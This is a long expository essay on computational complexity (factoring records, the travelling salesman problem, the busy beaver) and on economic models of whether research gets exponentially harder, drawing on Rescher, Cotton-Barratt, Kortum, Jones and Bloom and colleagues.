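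The 2ⁿ is only an upper limit, since a better method might exist. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a lower limit, which settled a 1979 conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that no method using only polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Anthropic's version shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This eventually overtakes every polynomial but is far below 2ⁿ. If c were 1, the lower limit for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would be about half a million operations, fewer than the matrix has entries, while the best known method needs around 10³⁰¹. Someone could therefore still find a method vastly faster than today's, though not a polynomial one in this sense.

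The proof also leaves open the more famous question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose answers it can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the new result doesn't settle this because an ordinary computer can manipulate the individual 0s and 1s of its input in any way, which gives it more room for shortcuts than addition and multiplication alone.

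### Factoring

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only as long as very large numbers are hard to factor. The programmer Hermann Stamm-Wilbrandt timed one factoring program on a single desktop processor. A 79-digit number took 70 seconds, a 100-digit number an hour and a half, and a 110-digit number almost 14 hours. In this range, each additional ten digits made factoring take eight or nine times as long.

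For larger numbers, the best method in use is the number field sieve. For a number N it takes about

e^(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps, which lies between polynomial and exponential. On an exponential curve, ten more digits would always multiply the work by the same factor. With the sieve, they multiply it by about 4 at 130 digits and by about 2.6 at 260. On a polynomial curve, doubling the number of digits would always multiply the work by the same factor, but with the sieve that factor is about 70,000 going from 65 digits to 130 and 2.7 million going from 130 to 260. If computing work grew exponentially, the length of the largest number that anyone could factor would therefore grow faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

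The table shows selected record factorizations. The last column applies the formula to each number, taking the work for 130 digits as 1.

| Date | Digits | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | 130 | 1 |
| August 1999 | 155 | 30 |
| April 2003 | 160 | 55 |
| December 2003 | 174 | 300 |
| May 2005 | 200 | 6,000 |
| February 2020 | 250 | 1.1 million |
| 3 September 2026 | 260 | 2.7 million |
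| 19 September 2026 | 270 | 7 million |

The early dates come from *Integer factorization records* and *Two hundred digit number factored* (2005). Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, credits Eric Lu with factoring the 260-digit number, RSA-260, which beat a record from 2020. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that sixteen days later an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, which has 270 digits (896 bits).

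The record grew by nearly 8 digits a year until 2005 and by only about 3 a year afterwards. It slowed because the computing work put into records grew more slowly. By the formula, that work doubled about every nine months until 2005, every two years until 2020, and every 2.4 years after that. The difficulty curve can't explain the slowdown, because adding ten digits multiplied the work by a smaller factor than before. After more than six years without a record, two came within sixteen days, so enough machines had probably been available for a while without anyone using them for this.

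Part of the early progress came from a better method. PrimePages' *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) records that factoring the 130-digit number with the number field sieve took a fraction of the computer time spent two years earlier on a 129-digit number with the older quadratic sieve. The later records used the same basic algorithm, so the rest of the increase came from faster machines, more of them, and better programs, though record sizes alone don't show how much better programs contributed and how much better machines did. For the 155-digit number in 1999, the final stage took nine days on a Cray supercomputer. In 2002, a team in Bonn needed a couple of months on about 25 PCs for a 158-digit number. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) likewise attributes the 270-digit record to coordinating computing capacity, not to a new algorithm.

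The usual minimum for an RSA key today is 2,048 bits. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking one would take about 2³⁴ (more than ten billion) times as much work as factoring RSA-260. If the work done in record factorizations doubled every year, those 34 doublings would bring a 2,048-bit key within reach in the 2060s. At the pace since 2020, it would take about 80 years.

Those dates assume that nobody finds a better method, and no proof rules one out. Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers, but as of 3 December there was no sign of one. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, reports that the Anthropic paper behind part of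 the speculation concerned theoretical attacks on newer encryption schemes. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that RSA is secure, because, as Aaronson (2026) points out in *Every call*, secure encryption of this kind requires P ≠ NP but isn't guaranteed by it.

Recent theoretical work on factoring has mostly proved what people could already do in practice. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said a set of AI-written Google papers proved the known speed of the number field sieve without unproven assumptions, but gave no faster way to break keys. Rousseau's *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^(o(1))* (2026) made a larger theoretical advance, for methods that use no randomness. Its guaranteed number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The best earlier guarantee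 was about N^(1/5) steps, which is 10⁵² for RSA-260. The sieve's formula gives only about 10²⁴ steps for the same number, so anyone who had forecast factoring records from the earlier guarantee would have been far too pessimistic.

### Exact tours and the busy beaver

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. There are 181,440 different routes through ten cities and about 60 million billion through twenty. If a computer can just manage twenty cities by checking every route, a computer 1,000 times faster can manage only 22. A more efficient exact method, which builds up the best routes through smaller groups of cities, takes about n²2ⁿ steps, or about 400 million for twenty cities. The work still slightly more than doubles with each added city.

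A problem with a huge number of possible solutions isn't necessarily hard. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the task of pairing n men with n women so that every couple is willing to date. There are n! ways to pair them, but introductory courses teach a method that takes polynomial time. A forecaster who assumes the only method is to try every pairing may greatly overestimate how quickly the problem gets harder as n grows.

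A problem's running time can also drop from exponential to subexponential without the problem becoming much easier to solve. In 3SAT, the task is to set n true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this takes time exponential in n. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a method that takes roughly e^(n/√log n) steps. With a million variables, √log n is less than 4, so the number of steps still has more than 100,000 digits.

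The busy beaver function, BB(n), grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. It is defined using Turing machines, which are a simple kind of program. When Turing machines with n internal states are started on an empty tape, some run forever and the rest eventually stop. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

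BB(n) outgrows every computable function. If some computable function were always at least as large as BB(n), anyone could find out whether a program ever stops by running it for the number of steps the function gives, because a program still running after that would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method for this exists. In October 2026 Jeffrey Ketchersid used Claude agents to show that BB(10) exceeds Graham's number, which is too large to write out in digits even with all the matter in the universe. A later result showed that the value of BB(230) can't be determined from the standard axioms of mathematics. Because BB(n) grows so fast, even doubling computing power every second would soon stop increasing the n we could reach. Faster computers alone would not have been enough to find BB(5), which people found by proving facts about particular machines.

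### When a steep curve doesn't matter

Programs solve the problem of finding the shortest tour surprisingly well, given how hard it is to solve exactly. They have found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses these figures against writers such as Ramez Naam, who argue that computational complexity will prevent AI from far surpassing human abilities. Complexity results usually describe how hard it is for a fully general method to solve the worst case exactly, but people rarely need a method that is fully general, exact and able to handle the worst case.

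Ordinary cases can be far easier than the worst one. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about n² steps on an unlucky list of n items, but it is usually faster than methods with a better worst-case guarantee. Gwern also quotes the researcher Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program translated a satellite-scheduling task into conditions like those of 3SAT, but with almost 20 million variables. It found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Specialised methods can also reduce the work. Sorting by comparing items takes about n log n steps, while a method designed for numbers from a limited range can take about n.

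People can sometimes replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot with poor vision can navigate by barcodes on the floor. Intelligence agencies that want to read encrypted messages can steal keys, bug computers and exploit faulty software, none of which requires factoring large numbers.

Gwern adds that running-time classes ignore constant factors, and that good code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster. A speedup of that size gives one competitor a large lead on a quadratic problem, but hardly any on a problem whose running time doubles with each added item. Gwern also replies that small gains can be valuable. For example, a 1% cut in costs would greatly help a shipping company with thin profit margins. That is often true, but it concerns how much the level of performance matters rather than how fast it rises.

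Complexity is still a fair guide to what is hard. Sorting takes n log n steps, while the known exact methods for simulating quantum systems take exponentially many, and a laptop can sort large lists but can't exactly simulate large quantum systems. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help. The Max Cut problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. But this too applies to the worst networks, and the same method often does much better on ordinary ones.

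Gwern is right about problems where an approximate answer is good enough or where the cases people care about have structure to exploit. Delivery routes meet both conditions. The steep curve applies in full when the answer must be exact and the cases have no useful structure, and cryptographers choose their keys to create such cases. A factor that is off by 0.05% is useless, and a number made from two large random primes has very little structure for an attacker to exploit. The choice of cases matters a great deal even when the answer must be exact. The record for a provably shortest tour rose from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 in 2006, a doubling about every five years. The n²2ⁿ curve would have allowed only a few dozen more cities over the same period.

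## Why might research get exponentially harder?

Nobody can count the steps to the next discovery in physics the way a computer scientist can count the steps a sorting method takes. People have therefore estimated how the difficulty of research changes by working backwards from the history of science, or by starting from assumptions about how many discoveries there are to make and how hard each one is.

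### Rescher's law

In his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that the number of "first-rate" discoveries had risen linearly while the resources going into science had risen exponentially. He inferred from this what he called a law of logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that if total effort doubles at regular intervals and discoveries arrive at a constant rate, each doubling of effort must add the same number of discoveries. According to a review of one of Rescher's later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 80% of all the scientists who ever existed were alive at the time, yet substantive innovation had stayed roughly constant.

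This inference depends on how discoveries are counted. If historians choose about the same number of first-rate discoveries from each decade, the total will rise linearly whatever scientists do. A tally of Nobel Prizes is an extreme case. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, also found that in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, returns grew more slowly when the standard of quality was higher. Within one field, major discoveries can therefore get harder faster than ordinary papers do.

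In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996), Rescher argues that research gets harder because new discoveries require increasingly powerful instruments. He compares research to exploration, with temperature, pressure, particle energy and similar quantities in place of geography. Scientists began with conditions close to those of everyday life and have since moved outwards to more extreme ones. They keep finding new phenomena, and Rescher doesn't expect these to run out. But once they have made the main discoveries that one generation of telescopes or accelerators allows, they need the next generation, which typically has to be about ten times more capable and costs more. He calls this an "arms race against nature". Progress gets harder still near physical limits such as the speed of light and absolute zero.

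In this picture, returns are logarithmic if each generation of instruments costs a fixed multiple of the last and leads to about the same number of major findings. Suppose each generation costs ten times as much as the last and leads to five findings. Four generations then cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units and produce 20 findings. A field whose spending grows tenfold every 20 years gets five findings every 20 years. If its spending stopped growing, the next five would take about 78 years and the five after that about 780. Rescher likewise concluded that progress in science as a whole would keep slowing down in a world without economic growth.

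Instruments can't be the whole explanation, though. Mathematicians don't need particle accelerators, and Wagner-Döbler found no difference in how well Rescher's principle fitted mathematics and physics.

### Many problems of unequal difficulty

Cotton-Barratt reached the same law from more general assumptions, before he knew of Rescher's work. He treats a field as a collection of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit. He assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so about as many problems take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that hard and easy problems have the same average benefit, and that no single problem is worth far more than all the others, since solving it would make the returns jump.

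Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. Each tenfold step up in difficulty contains roughly the same number of problems and brings roughly the same total benefit, but takes ten times as much work as the step before. Each tenfold increase in work therefore adds roughly the same benefit. The arithmetic is the same as for Rescher's instruments, and it applies to any field with a wide enough range of problems, such as lobbying for a list of policy changes or improving an industrial product.

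Nobody knows exactly how hard each problem is, and Cotton-Barratt considers how much the order in which researchers tackle problems matters. Researchers with perfect knowledge would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of work. If they knew nothing about the problems' difficulty, they might give each unsolved problem an equal share of effort. He expects real fields to fall between these extremes.

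Cotton-Barratt's main example has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of work and each of the others takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest takes about 125. All 100 take about 2,610 units. (He gives 2,484, the total for 99 problems.) The table shows how many problems researchers have solved after a given amount of work.

| Total work | Solved, easiest first | Solved, all in parallel |
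|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 |

When researchers take the easiest problems first, each doubling of work adds 13 or 14 solved problems, which is very close to logarithmic returns. When they work on the problems in parallel, successive doublings add 15, 17, 18 and 22. Returns still diminish, but more slowly, because each solved problem frees effort for the rest. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the number of problems solved per unit falls by a factor of 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 expected under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this deviation is mostly an artefact, since work in a real field usually raises new questions faster than it settles old ones. He allows that a closed project, such as the classification of finite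 simple groups in mathematics, might be an exception.

The logarithmic law fails both early and late in a field's development. At the start of the example, no problem is much harder than any other. Five units of work solve four problems and ten units solve eight, so doubling the work doubles the progress. At the end, no problems are left, and doubling the work again adds nothing. Wagner-Döbler's data fit the early part of this pattern, since a square-root law described the first phases of both disciplines better than a logarithmic one. Under a square-root law, exponentially growing effort still brings exponential progress, but the doubling time is twice as long. Extrapolating from a field's early decades may therefore wrongly suggest that exponential progress will continue.

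Logarithmic returns depend heavily on the assumption that benefit is unrelated to difficulty, which Cotton-Barratt supports only by saying that it seems to describe many real fields. Suppose instead that a problem 100 times as hard is worth ten times as much. Each tenfold step in difficulty then brings about 3.2 times the benefit of the last, and total benefit grows with the square root of total work, which is a power law. Total benefit also follows a power law if hard problems are as valuable as easy ones but more numerous. If easy problems are the most valuable, total benefit levels off. Logarithmic returns are the borderline between these cases, so a modest correlation in either direction makes a large difference over many doublings.

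How benefits combine also matters. Two improvements that each halve the cost of a product will usually cut it to a quarter together. If every doubling of cumulative production leads to the same number of such improvements, every doubling also cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is Wright's rule for manufacturing. The number of improvements then grows with the logarithm of cumulative production, and cost falls as a power law. Cotton-Barratt suggests on these grounds that the rapid improvement of computer chips and the exponentially rising expense of finding new drugs may come from the same underlying process, although people usually treat them as opposites.

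He also uses the law to estimate what extra research is worth. If the resources going into medical research grow by 3% a year, and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, then each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months. By the same law, a full doubling would add about 14 months. The method needs no list of unsolved problems, but it does need the gain in life expectancy to come from research and not from, say, fewer people smoking. (A single problem whose difficulty nobody knows calls for a different calculation.)

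### Taking the best of many draws

Cotton-Barratt adds up the benefits of all the problems that researchers solve. In many industries only the best solution counts, because a factory that has a better process stops using the old one. Research then works like the search for rare draws described earlier. The best of N draws is usually near the quality that a single draw has a 1 in N chance of exceeding, which gives a formula for each kind of tail:

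- With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = ln N.
- With a normal tail, the chance falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), which gives x = √(2 ln N).
- With a Pareto tail, the chance is x^(−α), which gives x = N^(1/α). A larger α means that very good ideas are rarer.

| Draws | Exponential tail | Normal tail | Pareto tail (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 10 |
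| 1 million | 13.8 | 5.3 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 6.4 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 7.4 | 10,000 |

If the number of draws grows exponentially, each row takes as long to reach as the one before, so the three columns show linear, slowing and exponential progress. (The normal formula runs slightly high.)

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) used this kind of model to explain why inventors in the United States were taking out about as many patents a year as before, even though the number of industrial researchers had grown rapidly for decades and productivity had risen. In earlier theories, inventions rose in proportion to research, so patents should have multiplied.

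The explanation relies on a fact about records, which Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, works through. Suppose an idea earns a patent only if it beats every previous idea for the same product. The first idea always does. The second has a 1/2 chance, the third 1/3, and so on, so the expected number of patents after N ideas is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

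A thousand ideas produce about 7.5 patents and a million produce about 14.4. Exponentially growing research therefore produces a steady flow of patents, for any continuous distribution of quality. If a first-rate discovery is one that beats everything before it, Rescher's law follows without assumptions about instruments or the spread of difficulties.

For productivity to grow at a steady percentage from a steady flow of patents, each patent must on average improve on the previous best by the same percentage, however good that best is. Write S(x) for the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x, with 1 as the lowest possible quality. When the current best is x, a record-breaking idea is at least y times better with probability S(xy)/S(x). This probability has to be the same for every x, including x = 1, where it equals S(y). So S(xy) = S(x)·S(y), and the only functions that satisfy this are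 powers, S(x) = x^(−α), which means the distribution must be Pareto. With α = 3, one record in eight at least doubles the previous best, and the average record is 50% better, at every stage of progress. With an exponential tail, each record instead adds the same number of units on average.

In Kortum's model, productivity grows at rate n/α when research effort grows at rate n, where 1/α measures how strongly productivity responds to research. If effort grows 3% a year and α is 3, productivity grows 1% a year. But statistical estimates generally put 1/α below 0.1, and Kortum calculates that with values that low, industrial research accounts for only 10% to 20% of observed productivity growth.

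How steeply research gets harder depends on how much past discoveries improve the pool of ideas that researchers draw from, which a model of search can't determine. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, points out that with a fixed number of researchers, ideas that beat the best so far become ever rarer and growth dies away. It attributes this to researchers who "are not keeping up with progress". Real researchers learn where to look; a modern engineer, for example, doesn't spend time reinventing the steam engine. If the worst idea that anyone still tries improves in step with the best one in use, a constant number of researchers can keep productivity growing exponentially, and research doesn't get harder. Kortum's 1994 paper leaves out such learning for simplicity and names it as a natural extension.

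### More combinations, thinner tails

Charles Jones was slightly uncomfortable with Kortum's result for a different reason. It assumes a Pareto distribution in order to explain growth, but economists usually explain Pareto distributions, such as those of wealth and city size, as a consequence of exponential growth. Jones's recipe model is meant to avoid that assumption. Since m ingredients make 2^m recipes, the number of draws grows far faster than exponentially if m grows exponentially. Putting N = 2^m into the formula for each tail gives the last column of the table, which runs from the thickest tail to the thinnest.

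| Tail | Draws grow exponentially | Ingredients grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Exponential progress | Explosive |
| Lognormal | Between linear and exponential | Faster than exponential |
| Exponential | Linear | Exponential |
| Normal | Square root of time | Exponential, at half the rate |
| Gompertz | Logarithm of time | Linear |

The number of ingredients itself has to grow exponentially. Jones notes that Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar studied an economy that gains one ingredient per period. The number of recipes then doubles each period, which is ordinary exponential growth, so they needed a Pareto tail, as Kortum did.

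Jones may still need a strong assumption about how the quality of ideas is distributed, because the tail now has to be thin enough as well as thick enough. If the logarithm of an idea's quality follows a normal distribution, as it would if many independent factors multiplied together, Jones's own calculation gives a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, which no economy has shown. Steady growth therefore still requires a particular range of tail shapes, though the range is wider than before and includes those of the normal and exponential distributions, which are more familiar than the Pareto, as well as the logistic and gamma.

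A large number of possible recipes also doesn't mean that many are good. Jones repeats a remark by the economist George Akerlof, who is said to have asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". Most recipes can be bad in Jones's model, since only the best one matters. There is some evidence that inventors work by combining technologies. A study of American patents that Jones cites found that new combinations of known technologies made up about half of patents in the 1800s and over three-quarters of recent ones. The flat patent counts that Kortum set out to explain also look less general now. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) discusses a study of American firms over 45 years that found patents per unit of research rising, which fits many small improvements better than a constant flow of large ones.

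### The Jones equation

In both search models, lasting growth depends on a growing number of researchers, which a growing population can supply. The equation that economists most often use to connect researchers with progress comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and it leaves out the details of search:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, such as an economy's productivity, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many produce twice as much in a year. If λ is ½, it takes four times as many to produce twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

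(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ / A^β

When A doubles, the percentage growth produced by the same researchers falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of A. If β is above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too.

Now let the number of researchers grow at a constant rate n. For A to grow at a constant rate g, the right-hand side must stay constant, so L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. L^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at βg. Therefore λn = βg, and

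g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 2 and 4% more researchers each year, technology improves by 2% a year. Growth tends towards this rate because if A grows more slowly, L^λ grows faster than A^β and the growth rate rises, while if A grows faster, the growth rate falls.

Jones wrote the equation to correct an influential model by Paul Romer, in which λ is 1 and β is 0. In Romer's model, percentage improvements never get harder, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones argued that this contradicted the record of industrialised economies. With any β above 0, a one-off doubling of researchers raises the growth rate only temporarily, but leaves the level of technology, A, permanently 2^(λ/β) times higher than it would have been. If the number of researchers then stays constant, A grows only as a power of time, such as the square root of time when β = 2.

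This makes n very important, and Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers whether better researchers could take the place of more researchers. He thinks it unlikely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years of it make every generation more productive than untrained workers by the same factor, which is a one-off gain. For quality to grow exponentially, people with twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour of schooling, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that. Population, by contrast, can grow exponentially simply because people have children in proportion to their number. (The argument changes if the technology does research itself, since L then depends on A.)

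The Jones equation gives power-law returns to research, though readers often infer logarithmic returns from its usual summary, "ideas are getting harder to find." If total work W is the sum of L^λ over time, reaching level A takes work proportional to A^β. Doubling the total work therefore multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is about 1.26 if β is 3 and 32 if β is 0.2. Those values of β are roughly Jones's estimates for the American economy and for computer chips, respectively. To give logarithmic returns, the equation would need a term that falls exponentially, such as e^(−aA), in place of A^(1−β). Exponentially growing research would then bring only linear progress in A.

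The power law and the logarithmic law are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose research effort grows steadily and both laws predict 2% growth in technology this year. After 20 years, technology would be 49% higher under the power law and 40% higher under the logarithmic law, a gap that measurement errors could easily hide. After 100 years, it would be 7.4 times its starting level under the power law and 3 times under the logarithmic law.

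Research does get exponentially harder under the Jones equation, however, if progress is counted in doublings of A, since each doubling takes 2^β times as much work as the last. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that it is often unclear whether A should be some measured quantity X, its logarithm or its exponential. They advise using whichever should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. That is a sensible way to fit the equation, but the equation then can't show whether progress is exponential, because anyone who chooses the scale this way has already assumed that it is.

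Smooth trends also leave λ and β uncertain, because when the number of researchers and the level of technology have both grown steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β. For example, if the number of researchers grows 3% a year, technology grows 1% a year whether λ = 1 and β = 3 or λ = ½ and β = 1.5. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled and then resumed its usual growth, technology would eventually be 26% higher than it would have been under either pair of values, but the speed of the gain would differ. Technology growth would initially rise to 2% a year under the first pair and 1.4% under the second, and about half of the extra progress would arrive within 23 years under the first and 46 under the second.

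## What has exponentially growing research effort produced?

### Chips, crops and years of life

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the percentage by which a technology improves each year, divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by a scientist's salary. Clancy's review of the evidence, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, explains that it is the number of scientists the money could hire if none of it went on equipment. For example, an industry had 1,000 effective researchers if it spent $20 million in 1950, when scientists earned $20,000, or $80 million in 2000, when they earned $80,000.

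The main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts the fall in research productivity at about 7% a year.

Although research productivity (the percentage gain per researcher) fell, transistor density still grew exponentially, and much faster than research effort. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If research productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as many researchers would have shortened the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. Chips are therefore a case of power-law returns. Progress was linear only if measured in doublings, which came every two years throughout.

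Crop yields responded far less to research than chip density did. Asterisk reports that yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research aimed at raising them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Yields therefore rose by 14% to 26% for each doubling of research effort, whereas chip density rose more than thirtyfold. Yields rose by only about 80% in total, so it is hard to tell whether their growth was linear or exponential. Over that range, a straight line and an exponential curve with the same endpoints are never more than 5% apart, and one bad summer can reduce a harvest by more than that.

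Clancy uses corn to show how much depends on the choice of measure. From 1980 to 2008, American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, starting from roughly 100, while total agricultural research stayed about constant. The growth rate fell from 1.5% a year to 1%, so research productivity fell by a third on Bloom and colleagues' definition. Measured in bushels added per year, it did not fall. If constant effort adds a constant number of bushels, then D(x) = x, and exponentially growing research would make yields grow exponentially. But the result also depends on which research is counted. Research aimed specifically at crop yields grew many times over, and measured against that input, the same gains imply a much steeper difficulty curve.

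The health evidence avoids the dispute about percentages because it measures absolute gains. Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of clinical trials or scientific articles, and found that the years saved per trial or article fell. Articles are an imprecise measure of effort, though. If researchers started spreading the same findings over more articles, measured productivity would fall even if actual productivity did not.

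Across the American economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Jones and colleagues found that total factor productivity (TFP) has risen in a nearly straight line since 1947. When TFP rises linearly, income per worker rises faster than linearly, because a more productive economy also builds up more capital. If capital earns a third of income, income per worker rises roughly as the 1.5th power of TFP. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) therefore predicts ever larger yearly gains in living standards, even though the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

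### Is constant progress the default?

In Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?*, Scott Alexander argues that these results should surprise nobody, because constant progress from exponentially growing effort should be the default expectation. He imagines that Wilhelm Wundt and nine friends, at the start of experimental psychology, had ten insights in a generation that each deserved a page in an introductory textbook. There are now about a hundred thousand experimental psychologists, but nobody expects them to produce a hundred thousand such insights. He estimates that ancient Greece had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet the Greeks worked out the size of the Earth, how to predict eclipses, and Euclid's geometry. He also says that life expectancy at 65 was rising by two years per decade in 1930. If the gains had grown with the number of biomedical researchers, they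 would have reached ten years per decade by about 1955, and old people's expected remaining years would have stopped falling.

Alexander heard three possible explanations at a conference on Bloom and colleagues' work: only a few brilliant people make progress, and they would be in the field anyway; universities have become worse places to do research; or researchers made the easy discoveries first. He accepts only the last. He argues that a larger population should contain more brilliant people, and that worsening institutions can't explain the pattern unless every field has been in decline since Athens. The argument about institutions is good for two thousand years of history but weaker for the past fifty years, because institutions could easily have got worse in many fields at once.

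His examples show that discoveries grow more slowly than the number of researchers, but they don't show that difficulty rises exponentially. Suppose the number of discoveries per year rises with the square root of the number of researchers. With a thousand times as many researchers as the Greeks, the modern West would then make about 32 times as many discoveries per year. If difficulty rises exponentially, it would make about as many as they did. The comparison with Greece rules out a thousand times as many, but I doubt anyone could say whether the true figure is closer to 32 or to 1. The difference matters a great deal to a forecaster because, with an exponentially growing workforce, the square-root rule gives exponential progress at half the workforce's growth rate, while exponential difficulty gives linear progress.

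Alexander also uses "constant" in two senses. Transistor counts grew by a constant percentage, which is exponential, while chemists found new elements at a roughly constant rate, which is linear. His default is a good reason to reject any forecast in which progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. To choose between a power law and a logarithmic law, a forecaster needs something more, such as Cotton-Barratt's assumption that hard problems are worth no more than easy ones.

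### Counting discoveries

In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler compared the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number who made first-rate contributions, to test whether the second number grows as the square root or the logarithm of the first. The square-root law fitted the early phases of each discipline, and the logarithmic law fitted the later ones. If the workforce grows exponentially, the square-root law implies exponential progress and the logarithmic law implies linear progress.

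The fit was loose, as the ratio of first-rate contributors to the logarithm of manpower fluctuated strongly. Wagner-Döbler took this as a sign that science advances in cycles. He also found that the number of formulas, theorems and axioms grew at least in proportion to mathematicians' work. Nineteenth-century mathematics therefore progressed exponentially when measured by theorems, but close to linearly in its later phases when measured by first-rate contributors.

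Later science shows a similar contrast. According to Clancy, papers per author stayed remarkably stable through the twentieth century, so the number of papers grew as fast as the number of authors. Exceptional work did not keep up. In a count based on two reference works, celebrated scientists became more common relative to the population from 1750 until about 1950 and rarer after that. Some of the recent fall may come from the time people take to recognise important work.

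The number of Nobel Prizes hardly changes, so counting them can't measure progress. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen instead asked scientists to compare pairs of prize-winning discoveries and pick the more important one. The answers gave no clear sign that discoveries since the 1940s have become more important. If great discoveries were still as easy to make, the winning ones should have become more impressive, because many more scientists now compete for the prizes.

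Species, elements and asteroids are easier to count, because nobody has to judge their importance. People tend to notice large mammals and large asteroids before small ones, and to isolate light elements before very heavy ones, so size and weight give a rough measure of how easy something was to find. By such measures, the ease of finding new mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets has fallen exponentially. Alexander illustrates this with two elements. A man discovered phosphorus in the 1670s by examining his urine. To make element 117, an international team took a rare isotope from Tennessee to Russia, bombarded it in an accelerator and inferred from the results that the element had existed for a few milliseconds.

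Falling ease doesn't by itself make progress linear. The number of discoveries per year is roughly effort multiplied by ease:

e^(gt) · e^(−ht) = e^((g−h)t)

Here g is the growth rate of effort and h is the rate at which ease declines. If effort doubles every 20 years and ease halves every 20 years, discoveries arrive at a constant rate and the total rises linearly. If ease halves only every 40 years, the number of discoveries per year doubles every 40 years. The number of known elements fits the linear case, but the number of known minor planets does not. Astronomers now know of more than a million minor planets and found most of them after 2000, because automated telescopes improved much faster than the size of the asteroids left to find decreased.

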